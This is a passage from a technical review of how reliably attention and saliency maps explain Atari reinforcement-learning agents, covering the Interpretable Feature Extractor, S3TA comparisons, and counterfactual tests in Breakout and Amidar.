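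Horsch and colleagues argue that their masks generalise better because the decision about a pair in the first layer depends on only two tokens. That is true, but each token combines all the pixels in its window. With the standard Atari encoder, nine tokens can cover the whole frame, and with IMPALA a single token near the middle can. The paper does list localised features among its assumptions. Its pictures of Dodgeball show attention concentrated around the player, but how literally they can be read depends on the encoder's windows, which the sparsity penalty doesn't change.

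## The Interpretable Feature Extractor: attention before the windows overlap

A sparse attention map is easy to place on the screen only if each of its cells depends on a small, known set of pixels. In 2025, Pham and Cangelosi built an agent with this property, using a design they call the Interpretable Feature Extractor (IFE). The IFE computes attention while each cell still covers its own separate square of pixels, and lets the windows overlap only afterwards. Their paper makes the most direct case that attention maps are unreadable because of spatial loss. The published maps look clearer than those of earlier agents, but it is less certain that the geometry is the reason.

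### Two stages

The first stage takes the usual stack of four greyscale images, each 84 by 84 pixels. Its first layer has filters 3 pixels wide with a stride of 3, and its second has filters 2 cells wide with a stride of 2. Because each filter is as wide as its stride, the windows in each layer don't overlap. The width goes from 84 to 28 to 14 with nothing left over, which gives 196 cells. Each cell depends on 6 by 6 grey pixels, or about 11 columns by 15 rows of the original screen. Stretching the attention map over the input puts each cell's weight on exactly those pixels, so the displacement formula gives zero everywhere.

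Two small fully connected layers then score each cell, and a softmax over the 196 scores gives the attention map. Pham and Cangelosi display this single map by enlarging it and laying it over a darkened copy of the input.

The second stage is an ordinary overlapping encoder. In the main version, which uses a variant of Rainbow, it consists of a max pooling layer, two residual blocks from the IMPALA encoder and a final max pooling layer. Its windows grow quickly. A cell after the residual blocks depends on 9 by 9 pooled cells, which depend on 19 by 19 attention cells, or 114 pixels along each axis, which is wider than the frame. This doesn't affect the attention map, because the agent has already computed it.

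This improves placement for the ball from the earlier examples, which is 2 pixels wide and centred 21 grey pixels from the left and 42 from the top. In the standard encoder, fifteen cells depend on the ball, and the spot could appear 15 pixels to its left and 24 above it. In the IFE's grid, the border between two rows of cells runs through the middle of the ball, so two cells contain it. Whichever cell gets the weight, the spot is centred 3 pixels above or below the ball's centre, or 7.5 rows of the original screen.

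Assuming all pixels in a window matter equally, the pixel that mattered lies on average 1.5 grey pixels from the centre of its block along each axis, compared with 9.4 for a stretched map from the standard encoder. S3TA draws smaller blocks than the IFE, but each S3TA cell depends on more than seven times as much of the screen as an IFE cell does.

### The comparison in Pong and Enduro

The most relevant experiment compares the IFE with the same model using overlapping filters in the first stage. Pham and Cangelosi show five consecutive inputs from Pong and five from Enduro. With non-overlapping windows, the bright spots on the attention map follow the ball and the cars, apart from trails from the stacked frames. With overlapping windows, the map looks distorted and blurred, and it shows several spots for one object and what they call "random shifts".

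This is better evidence than a comparison with another group's agent, because the learning algorithm and the attention mechanism stay the same. But Pham and Cangelosi compared the maps by eye. They did not measure the distance between spots and objects or ask readers to predict the agent's behaviour from the maps. They acknowledge that there is no standard benchmark for interpretability and describe their verdict as intuitive.

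The paper also doesn't give the filter sizes of the overlapping version. If that version produces a 7 by 7 grid, for example, the two sets of maps differ in resolution as well as overlap, and the coarse grid alone would make a map of Pong look blurred.

Widening the filters in the IFE's second layer from 2 cells to 4, with the same stride and one cell of padding on each side, would give a cleaner comparison. The grid would still have 14 by 14 cells, and every window would still be centred on its block. The windows would be 12 pixels wide, so a pixel away from the edges would lie in four of them. If the maps became unreadable, the likely cause would be splitting or blur, since the centres wouldn't be displaced. If they stayed clear, overlap by itself would be fairly harmless.

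Small windows alone are not enough to produce coherent maps, since the Free-Lunch Saliency maps became less coherent when the attention module came right after the first layer, where windows are only 8 pixels wide. Those windows did overlap, but the agent also used SoftPlus, which lets every cell have a high weight at once. The IFE uses softmax, so raising one cell's weight lowers the others. Pham and Cangelosi credit the softmax with making the mask clear, so some of the improvement they attribute to separate windows may come from it. Both versions in their own comparison presumably use softmax, which is why the missing filter sizes matter so much.

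### Scores, with two columns exchanged

Pham and Cangelosi trained four models on 57 games for 50 million frames each. The models build on a variant of Rainbow that Schmidt and Schmied proposed in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) to reduce the data and computing power needed for training. In Pham and Cangelosi's table, the median and mean column labels are almost certainly swapped for these four models.

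As printed, the agent without attention has a median of 922.43 percent and a mean of 139.75 percent over 57 games. That median would require at least 29 games with scores of 922.43 or more, totaling at least 26,750. The mean gives a total of only 7,966 for all 57 games, so the other 28 would have to average about −671 percent or lower, on a scale where random play scores 0. Hardly any Atari game allows a score that far below random play.

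A mean far above the median is also normal for Atari, because a few games produce scores in the thousands. In Mott and colleagues' S3TA results, the mean over 57 games is about four times the median.

The same table also compares the IFE with S3TA on six games, and there the median and mean labels are right. The six S3TA scores that Mott and colleagues published have a median of 1,513.9 percent and a mean of 1,796.8 percent, nearly the same as the table's figures. Below, the medians and means of the 57-game rows are swapped.

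| Model | Games | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow variant without attention | 57 | 140% | 922% |
| Attention with overlapping filters | 57 | 146% | 955% |
| IFE, first stage only | 57 | 134% | 896% |
| Full IFE | 57 | 157% | 944% |
| S3TA | 6 | 1,513% | 1,797% |
| Full IFE | 6 | 1,550% | 1,970% |

The full IFE has the best median and the second-best mean. Separate windows therefore seem to reduce performance little, if at all, as long as an ordinary encoder follows them. Using only the first stage lowers the median by 9 percent and the mean by 6 percent compared with overlapping attention. The table doesn't include the spread between training runs, so differences this small could be noise.

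The comparison with S3TA is less informative. Pham and Cangelosi explain that they used only six games because S3TA has no open-source code and takes a lot of computing power to train. But their S3TA figures match those published by Mott and colleagues, who reported scores for all 57 games, so a full comparison required no retraining. S3TA would have won that comparison, with a median of 407 percent and a mean of 1,649 percent.

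S3TA had much more training than the IFE, though. Pham and Cangelosi report 200 million frames for S3TA, four times as many as for the IFE. Mott and colleagues report 2 billion for the agents in their experiment on top-down attention, and if their main agents trained equally long, the difference is fortyfold. The IFE may well learn faster than S3TA, but comparing the final scores of agents with such different amounts of training doesn't establish that.

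### Can geometry explain S3TA's maps?

Pham and Cangelosi found faults in S3TA's attention maps for most of the games. In Space Invaders, one head's attention to the enemies appears too far to the top left, and another's too far to the bottom left. In Riverraid, where the player flies up a river and refuels from tanks, one head's spot lies to the left of a fuel tank. A different head has several spots around the same tank, some to the left and some above. Pham and Cangelosi attribute these faults to the overlapping convolutions.

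Their formula alone can't explain this pattern. All four heads read the same grid, so a given cell has the same window and the same block on the map whichever head gives it weight. Displaced centres would therefore shift every head's spots in the same direction at a given place. S3TA's inferred padding also keeps the vertical displacement below 5 rows and makes the sideways displacement zero, so a spot that is clearly too far to the left must have another cause.

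Several causes could produce such shifts, and they would leave different traces.

| Cause | Expected shift in S3TA | Fit with the reported shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced centres | None sideways, at most 5 rows vertically, equal for all heads | Poor |
| Heads choosing different cells whose windows contain the object | Any direction, up to 18 columns or 22 rows | Good for spots close to the object |
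| Memory of earlier frames | Usually towards places where the object has been | Possible for spots above the fuel tank, poor for those to its left |
| Learned strategy | Depends on the head and the game, at any distance | Possible, hard to rule out by looking |

The choice between overlapping windows is the best explanation for the shifts around the fuel tank. If the tank lies in the windows of sixteen cells, one head can focus on a cell to the left of the tank while another gives high weights to several cells around it. This is splitting, which overlapping convolutions do cause. Pham and Cangelosi are probably right about the role of overlap in these examples, although the displacement formula describes the wrong part of it. They give no distances, so it isn't clear whether all the spots lie within the limits in the table.

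Memory could contribute in two ways. The encoder's recurrent layer can carry evidence from one cell to its neighbours. S3TA also forms each query from its memory's state at the previous time step, four screens earlier, so a query that selects by position may point to where an object was. For an object that moves 2 pixels per screen, that is 8 pixels, or one cell, behind. In Riverraid the scenery scrolls straight down the screen, so this lag could put a spot above the tank but could not easily put it to the left.

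In Space Invaders, the enemies form a tight block of nearly identical figures. An attention spot to the top left of one enemy may actually mark its neighbour, so the direction of the apparent shift depends on which enemy the viewer assumes it marks.

### Unreadable heads and unreadable games

Some of S3TA's maps have no obvious connection with the screen. Pham and Cangelosi say the attention of one head in Atlantis and one in James Bond looks random. The encoder is unlikely to be the cause, because all the heads use the same windows, and a spatial fault bad enough to make one head's map unreadable should damage the others too.

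A more ordinary explanation is that the agent doesn't need all four heads. The LSTM that chooses the actions can learn to ignore one head's answer, and training on rewards then has little effect on where that head attends. Replacing the head's answer with its average over many frames would test this. If the score doesn't change, the agent was making little use of that head.

Pham and Cangelosi also show four games in which S3TA scored more than 10 percent on the human scale but its attention is hard to understand. They take this as a sign of a severe spatial problem, because an agent that has learned to score must be attending to something meaningful. Some of the games support this argument much better than others. Mott and colleagues reported S3TA scores of 12 percent in Chopper Command, 64 percent in Ice Hockey, 644 percent in Crazy Climber and 744 percent in Boxing.

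The Chopper Command agent had barely learned the game, so we don't need geometry to explain its attention map. An attention agent can get stuck this way because it can connect an object to a reward only if it is already looking at the object when the reward arrives. Boxing and Crazy Climber are much better examples, since the agent plays both far better than a person does.

Even so, it would be surprising if geometric error distorted the attention map most in Boxing. The screen shows two large boxers in an otherwise empty ring, so an error of 18 columns would often still leave the spot on or beside one of them. The encoder's windows are also the same as in Ms. Pac-Man, where the attention followed the corridors and matched the blur test. A game's layout can make the same error look better or worse, but a map that makes no sense seems more likely to result from something that differs between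 the trained agents, such as the queries they learned.

The IFE provides evidence that attention maps can blur for reasons other than geometry. Pham and Cangelosi report that in some games the agent got stuck doing nothing, the screen stayed the same, and the attention became blurred. These blurred maps came from an encoder with no overlap before the attention and no displacement. The researchers had to train several times on games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, so at least some of the clear maps came from repeated attempts. This qualifies the claim that the IFE's maps are clear in all 57 games regardless of the score.

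Pham and Cangelosi also consider the heads' numbering inconsistent, because head 3 attends to the player's character in Space Invaders but head 1 does so in Riverraid. The numbering is arbitrary, since a separate agent learned each game and nothing in training assigns a role to a particular head. A single map is easier to read than four, but it hides any division of labour between heads, such as the one the blur test revealed in Ms. Pac-Man.

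Settling the dispute about shifts would require measuring them. A researcher could read object positions from the console's memory, as Beylier and colleagues do, and record the direction and distance from each bright cell to the nearest object over thousands of frames. Shifts that vary with screen position would suggest displacement, shifts that reverse when the object turns round would suggest memory, and a scatter that ends at the edge of the window would suggest splitting. S3TA has no public code, so this would probably require a new implementation.

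### Do separate windows lose parameter sharing?

Pham and Cangelosi argue that non-overlapping convolutions preserve position but lose parameter sharing, and that this makes the agent learn less efficiently. They added the second stage to resolve what they see as a dilemma between interpretability and performance.

Parameter sharing usually means that a layer uses the same weights at many positions. Non-overlapping convolutions do this too, even though their neighbouring windows have no pixels in common. A filter in the IFE's first layer has 36 weights, 3 by 3 for each of four images, and the layer applies them at all 784 positions. Without sharing, the same channel would need 28,224 weights.

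The first stage may score lower on its own for simpler reasons. Removing the second stage removes the pooling and the residual blocks, and with them most of the network's depth. Each cell also covers only a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, so the layers that choose the action have to do all the combining of information across patches. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of overlap. One test would be to add layers with filters one cell wide to the first-stage model, which would make it deeper without making its windows overlap. If its scores then caught up, the missing depth would explain the gap.

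The dilemma may therefore be less fundamental than the paper suggests. Judging by the averages, the second stage restores some performance, but that doesn't show that the first stage had lost parameter sharing.

### What the cells preserve

Pham and Cangelosi describe non-overlapping convolutions as fully preserving spatial information. These convolutions do guarantee that each pixel belongs to exactly one cell, but an object can still span several cells.

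A ball 2 pixels wide crosses a cell border in one of its six possible horizontal positions relative to the grid, and likewise vertically. If all positions are equally likely, the ball lies in more than one cell 31 percent of the time, and in four cells 3 percent of the time. Splitting is therefore much rarer than in the standard encoder, where a small object in mid-screen always lies in at least sixteen windows. The cells that share the ball are also adjacent, so they can't produce bright spots far from it.

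Splitting an object between cells can change its brightness on the attention map, though. Suppose a whole ball gives its cell a score of 5 and every other cell scores 0. The ball's cell gets 43 percent of the weight. Now the ball moves one pixel, half of it enters the next cell, and the scoring network gives each half a score of only 2. The two cells together get 7 percent. A viewer would see the ball dim and brighten again a moment later, although it had only crossed a border between cells. Training may teach the network to recognise half a ball, but the architecture doesn't ensure it.

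Overlapping windows make placement ambiguous, but they are better in this respect. A small object that crosses the border of one window usually lies completely inside another, so the scoring network still gets an intact view of it.

The map doesn't show positions within a cell either, but each cell covers only 6 by 6 pixels, so the uncertainty is small and known.

### What the scoring network cannot know

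The IFE scores each cell using only that cell's channels. It has no position code and no padding before the attention, and the windows don't overlap. Two patches with identical pixels in all four images therefore get identical weights, regardless of their position or surroundings.

In Space Invaders, a bullet just above the player's ship and an identical bullet at the other end of the screen get the same weight if they sit at the same place within their cells. The weight therefore can't reflect which bullet is about to hit. The scoring network also can't distinguish two enemies of the same kind unless the grid divides them differently. The agent can use their positions on the screen only in the second stage, which combines the cells after the attention map is finished.

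S3TA's attention is more flexible because its queries depend on memory and can select by position. It can attend to a particular patch of black sky beside the ship to detect anything that crosses it. The IFE cannot do this because it gives identical black patches the same attention.

This may largely explain why the IFE's maps are so easy to read. Viewers often see attention to an empty place as an error, and the IFE can hardly produce it. It can only select kinds of patches, and on an Atari screen the patches that differ from the background mostly contain objects. A network that learned little more than to highlight whatever isn't background would produce sharp spots on the ball, the paddle and the enemies in most games.

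Two of the paper's observations are compatible with this explanation. Pham and Cangelosi found clear maps in all games regardless of how well the agent scored, which is surprising if the maps reflect what a successful agent has learned to use. They also had agents trained on Krull and Hero play each other's game, and the attention still appeared on sensible places. They interpret this as a partial transfer of knowledge and as evidence that the map remains reliable on unfamiliar screens. But a general object detector would transfer just as well, and its maps would reveal little about either agent's strategy.

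The scoring network of an untrained IFE already gives different weights to patches with different contents, so some objects will probably stand out in its maps by chance. Comparing the maps before and after training, on the same frames and with the same brightness scale, would take little compute and show how much of the apparent focus comes from the rewards.

### Can later layers brighten a dim cell?

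Locations with low values after the multiplication aren't guaranteed to be negligible, because the later layers can multiply small numbers by large ones. Pham and Cangelosi, however, write that only important locations have high values after the multiplication and the rest are negligible, and readers of an attention map usually assume this too.

In the ball example, the ball's cell has 43 percent of the weight, and each of the other 195 cells has 0.29 percent. The ball's cell is 148 times brighter than any other, so the ball is the only bright spot on the screen. Together, however, the dim cells hold 57 percent of the weight. If one of them contains the paddle, and the paddle has its own channel, a later layer can give the paddle as much influence as the ball by weighting that channel 148 times more heavily. If five layers split this increase equally, each needs a factor of about 2.7.

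The first stage can also do it on its own, by giving the paddle's channel a very high value and the paddle's cell a low score. Like Free-Lunch Saliency and unlike Region-Sensitive Rainbow, the IFE doesn't scale the features to a fixed length before it applies the weights.

Max pooling limits the effect somewhat. It keeps the largest value of each channel within a window 3 cells wide, so a dim object disappears if a bright one nearby uses the same channel. A dim paddle survives if it is far from the ball and has its own channel.

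Experiments are needed to show whether trained agents use this possibility. Mott and colleagues tested S3TA by removing all weights below 10 percent of the largest, and its scores did not clearly change. That result doesn't carry over to the IFE. S3TA adds up all its cells, which mixes a dim cell's contribution with those of the bright ones, while the IFE keeps every cell in its place, so later layers can still use it separately. The same test would be easy to run on the IFE. In the example, it would remove more than half of the total weight, and if the agent still played well, the dim cells would be negligible.

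### Was the problem new?

Yang and colleagues had worked on the spatial problem before Pham and Cangelosi, who believed they were the first to address and solve it in attention models. Nikulin and colleagues had too, painting each weight over its whole window and building their Dense encoder to get finer maps.

A 2020 framework by Wenjie Shi, Gao Huang and colleagues also produces fine-grained attention masks, which show the evidence behind an agent's decisions. Pham and Cangelosi cite this work and mention that it trains a decoder to produce the mask. The GitHub user shiwj16 published code for the framework in *SSINet*.

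Apart from the displacement formula, the new part of the 2025 paper seems to be removing all window overlap before the attention and restoring it afterwards. This is simpler than most of the alternatives because it needs no second network or special way of drawing the map, and it works in a single forward pass.

Pham and Cangelosi list as limitations that they fully evaluated the extractor with only one Rainbow variant and tried the single-image A3C version in just a few games. They did not study how efficiently that version learns, and they leave open how the extractor works with other learning algorithms. The A3C examples include Boxing, Chopper Command, Crazy Climber and Ice Hockey, the four games where they found S3TA's maps hard to understand. The A3C agent's attention is readable in these games even though it has an LSTM after the extractor. So memory after the attention doesn't make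 a map unreadable, but S3TA's memory inside the encoder might.

No one appears to have published an independent replication by December 2026, or a follow-up that measures where the spots fall. The widened-filter version described above would be a good place to start because it changes one layer and keeps the same grid, centres and softmax.

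## Counterfactual tests in Breakout and Amidar: when a well-placed map still misleads

A bright spot can lie exactly on an object and still mislead people about the agent. Perturbation saliency is useful for studying this because each score comes from blurring a known place on the screen, so a stretched grid can't be the cause of the error.

Greydanus and colleagues checked the placement of their maps by deliberately making one location important. They added a few pixels at the top of the frame that revealed an expert agent's move, and trained new agents to copy the expert. For control agents, the same pixels held random values. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The maps also helped 31 students judge which of two Breakout agents was more robust. Without the maps, 35 percent picked the control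 agent, and with them 58 percent did.

This is an easy case, though, because a hint has only one sensible use. An agent can use a wall of bricks or a score display in many ways, and a highlighted spot on the bricks may look the same for all of them.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for saliency-based claims about agents and found 46 claims in 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. In one of the three, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they put an extra pellet next to a familiar one. The agent made its usual moves and left the pellet uneaten.

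More than half of the claims in the full list come from work on built-in attention: 17 from Region-Sensitive Rainbow, five from S3TA and four from Free-Lunch Saliency. None of these 26 claims was tested with a further experiment. (Atrey and colleagues count the 17 under gradient saliency because Yang and colleagues used derivatives to draw their masks.) Mott and colleagues ran checks on S3TA, but not on the claims about trip wires or path scanning that appear in the list.

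Some claims are unfalsifiable, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. This form requires each part to be specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

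Blurring a patch of the screen produces a picture that the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and had the game render the new picture. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games in which a researcher can set every brick, enemy and score. ToyBox also gives the exact position of each object, so they could average the saliency inside a box around it.

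They trained agents with the A2C algorithm and the standard encoder for 40 million steps, and made three kinds of map for each altered state. Two were the gradient and perturbation maps described earlier. The third, object saliency, is made by painting over a whole object in the background colour and measuring how much the agent's outputs change. They included built-in attention in the survey but did not test it, so their results don't directly show how reliable attention maps are.

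### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A ball that gets through a gap in the wall can bounce along the top and score quickly. Strong agents often open such a gap, called a tunnel, which tends to be bright on saliency maps. Greydanus and colleagues saw saliency appear at the far left of the wall and stay there for 70 frames while the agent dug.

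Atrey and colleagues restate the popular explanation in the fixed form they use for such claims: the bricks are salient, therefore the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and so it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If this is right, a tunnel somewhere else should be about as bright on the saliency map.

| Change to the game | Expected saliency on the tunnel | Observed |
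|---|---|---|
| Bricks mirrored | Similar, at the new position | Pattern not preserved |
| Bricks, ball and paddle mirrored | Mirror image of the original | Not a mirror image |
| Bricks shifted left | About the same | Weaker |
| Bricks shifted right | About the same | Stronger |
| Bricks shifted, ball and paddle moved to the far left | About the same | Still uneven |

Mirroring only the bricks would be a weak test, because it also changes the tunnel's distance from the ball, and a good player might care less about a distant tunnel. Mirroring everything keeps that distance the same, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that this agent aims at tunnels in general.

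The map probably put the original spot in the right place, since blurring the tunnel there did change the agent's outputs, so this result doesn't count against the map. The result is also consistent with a narrower explanation, that the agent had learned to use a tunnel in one part of the wall. The test covers one agent, and it compares saliency rather than where the agent then sent the ball.

### Could the encoder cause the asymmetry?

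The standard encoder may respond differently to a tunnel that has moved. A pattern on the feature grid keeps its values only if the picture moves by a multiple of 8 grey pixels. A shift of d screen columns becomes 0.525d grey pixels, which is never an exact multiple of 8 for a whole number of columns. A shift of 61 columns comes very close to four cells, but a shift of 53 ends almost halfway between two cells. The channels can then hold quite different values, as the tests of shift sensitivity in image classifiers suggest.

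If striding were the main cause, the saliency on the tunnel should rise and fall as the bricks move, returning to roughly its old level about every 15 columns. Atrey and colleagues found that it weakened to the left and strengthened to the right, which fits striding poorly.

The layers after the grid are a better candidate. The fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 49 cells, so what the agent learns about a tunnel on the right doesn't carry over to the left. An agent that always digs on the same side gets little practice with the other. Mirroring the screen may also change how the encoder's filters respond. The encoder's windows are symmetric about the middle of the screen, but its learned filters may not be, so a filter that responds to the left edge of a gap may ignore the right edge.

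All of this is a hypothesis, since Atrey and colleagues did not test whether the encoder causes the asymmetry, and nobody else appears to have done so. One could test this by training the same network on randomly mirrored frames, with the left and right actions swapped to match. If its saliency became symmetric, lack of practice would be enough to explain the asymmetry, and there would be little reason to blame the architecture. In either case, the asymmetry would be a real property of the agent, and the mistake would be expecting the agent to treat all tunnels alike.

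### The score in Amidar

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score as a guide to its position on a memorised route, and tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways.

Every change made the agent collect less reward, usually because it died earlier. But the saliency on the score followed almost the same course as in the normal game. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency over the first 1,000 time steps.

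| Displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

The paper's text describes the correlations for object saliency as insignificant for all but one change, but its table shows them as significant for every change except the fixed score. This discrepancy matters less than it seems, because even the largest correlation accounts for under 8 percent of the variation, and the p-values treat 1,000 successive moments of a game as independent observations, which they certainly aren't.

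The agent played worse when only the score was changed, so it was using the score, and the map had marked the right place. But the saliency was about equally strong whether the agent played moderately or much worse than usual, so it couldn't be used to tell how the agent used the score.

### Enemies that seem brighter when they are close

The maps also gave Atrey and colleagues the impression that enemies near the player were more salient, as if the agent were looking out for danger. They recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. Then they moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured again. If the impression is right, the correlations between saliency and distance should be negative.

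| Enemy | Object saliency, observed | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, observed | Perturbation saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

(The paper prints −0.298 for enemy 2 in the first column, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.03, so a zero has probably gone missing.)

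Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency was never correlated with enemy distance. This is roughly true of object saliency, except for enemy 4, but wrong for perturbation saliency, which was higher for all five enemies when they were close. The correlation nearly vanished once the researchers set the distance themselves. This result supports their case better than their own summary does, because a viewer could have noticed a real pattern and still been wrong about its cause.

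For four of the five enemies, moving the enemy next to the player didn't make it look more important. This counts against the idea that close enemies look important because a blur centred on them also hides part of the player, since that would have happened in the altered frames too. However, the p-values imply only about 110 to 150 altered frames for each of those four enemies, so the test could have missed a weak effect.

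### When a prediction from a map comes true

Beylier and colleagues had more success with a simpler prediction. They added up the saliency on all brick pixels in Breakout and found that DQN and the related QR-DQN agents ended with about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks, while A2C and PPO agents had about 20 percent. When they changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their score at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which none of the agents attended to much, had no measurable effect.

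They also traced part of the difference to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that DQN learns from. DQN agents with small buffers had less saliency on the bricks and coped better with the new colour.

This prediction was only that the agent depends on the bricks, not that it aims at a gap in them. Bricks are also easy to hit with an imprecise map because they fill a wide band of the screen. Small objects close together are harder to hit. In a custom version of Pong, gradient and perturbation maps put more than 60 percent of their saliency on the background, and more on the agent's score than the sharper method did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that saliency from the paddle may spill onto the score when the paddle is near the top. A viewer would then wrongly conclude from the misplaced saliency that the agent reads its score.

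An agent can also attend to the right object and still choose badly, so a sensible attention map isn't evidence that the agent decided well. Guo and colleagues looked at the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Frostbite, the agent attended to the igloo's entrance instead of its own figure, which an enemy was approaching. But in Ms. Pac-Man, it attended to its figure, as people did, and still failed to run from the ghost. In Seaquest, it attended to the empty oxygen bar but didn't surface.

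### Measuring faithfulness without a viewer

Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that when an explanation fails in the ToyBox experiments, it is unclear whether the map was faulty or the viewer misread it. They tested five perturbation methods on DQN agents in four games, using measures that need no human interpretation.

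One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining a learned decision. Most methods passed, but the formula that Greydanus and colleagues used depended little on the output layer because it adds up the changes in all action scores. Counting only the change in the chosen action's score largely fixed this. Atrey and colleagues used the original formula for their perturbation maps, so those maps may have been less sensitive to the agent's choice than the other two kinds.

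The other measure starts with a completely hidden frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, the most salient first. If the map is faithful, the score of the chosen action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The results depended heavily on what covered the hidden pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps made with black patches reached 3.08 when black covered the frame, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When random noise covered it, they reached 0.54, below the 0.85 for random maps. Maps made with grey patches reached only 0.32 on black but 2.98 on noise.

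Huber and colleagues also distinguished the agent's estimate of how good a situation is from its preferred action. SARFA, the method that best isolated the preferred action, never highlighted the score in the Ms. Pac-Man maps they examined, while the other methods often did. A highlighted score may therefore mainly reflect the agent's estimate of future reward.

They did not test built-in attention, but the uncovering test could replace human gaze for comparing stretched maps with correctly centred ones. Each block of a stretched 7 by 7 map contains 144 pixels, so the brightest block is visible after two steps. If the ball lies outside that block, it stays hidden from the agent until a dimmer block is uncovered.

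### Are the highlighted pixels enough?

Highlighted pixels may matter without being enough for the decision. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, built an image classifier that tests this every time it runs. One network produces a mask M with values between 0 and 1, and a second network classifies the masked image

x_masked = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ N

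where x is the original image and N is noise with the same average and spread. Since the mask acts on pixels, no overlapping windows come between the map and the image. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, accuracy was 68.0 percent with the mask, compared with 70.2 percent for an ordinary classifier. On the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-100 it fell from 75.5 to 67.0 percent.

The surviving pixels are enough for the second network to produce its answer. This result is weaker than it sounds because the first network sees the whole image, so the shape of the mask can carry information about what was hidden. Formby and colleagues also accept that a mask doesn't fully explain the decision. They tested photographs and medical scans, but no game-playing agents.

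For Atari, Krauss and Yairi come closest. They looked for the smallest share of features that still gave 97 percent of the best accuracy in predicting a player's next action. This share was below 8 percent in most of their six games. Masks based on predicted human gaze did much worse. New agents given only the 16 percent of features people were likely to look at played poorly in every game. As with their agent maps, these results show only which features are enough for a new network.

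*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) removes the background from the frame before a convolutional agent sees it, leaving only detected objects. The agent therefore can't rely on background details, but the object detector chooses the mask, not the agent. For attention that a trained agent computes itself, the closest thing to a sufficiency test is still the one by Mott and colleagues, who removed cells with low attention weights in S3TA rather than pixels.

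### Measuring the displacement directly

Moving one object through known positions on an otherwise fixed screen, like the pasted fish in Seaquest, would measure displacement directly. For the standard encoder with a stretched map, the geometry predicts the result. Let x be the object's distance from the left edge in grey pixels, and let o be how far the centre of the chosen cell's window lies to the right of the object. Then

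spot − object = 0.5(x − 42) + 1.5o

as long as the window's centre is between 18 and 66. Plotted against x, the error should rise by half a pixel per pixel, with small steps because the spot can only jump from cell to cell. That slope comes from the encoder. The agent's learned preference for a certain place within the window, o, moves the line up or down but doesn't tilt it. If the slope is zero, displaced centres aren't the problem.

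*Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measures how accurately its attention model locates the player. The model learns which part of the screen the player controls, and the paper compares the predicted cell on a 9 by 9 grid with the player's true position in the console's memory. In four games, the prediction was typically one or two cells off. Each cell is about 18 columns wide and 23 rows tall on the original screen.

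The paper doesn't separate the causes of this error. It scales the true position to the grid in proportion to the screen, which makes the same assumption as stretching the map. If the model used the first two layers of the standard encoder, which also give a 9 by 9 grid, displaced centres would add at most 0.6 cells along each axis. The rest would have to come from the choice of cell or from incomplete learning. Incomplete learning plays a part, because the error jumped when the player entered a new room and then fell again.

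Outside Atari, *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores saliency maps against the pixels that matter for simulated control tasks. Its best agent reached an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance, but an F1 score of only 0.57. These scores measure overlap, so they don't show whether the errors have a consistent direction.

Nobody appears to have published the slope for an attention map that an Atari agent itself acts on. Measuring it in ToyBox would be fairly easy for an agent without memory, such as Region-Sensitive Rainbow or the overlapping version of Pham and Cangelosi's extractor. DARQN and S3TA would be harder to test because they remember earlier frames, and Atrey and colleagues expect repeated interventions to work badly on such agents.
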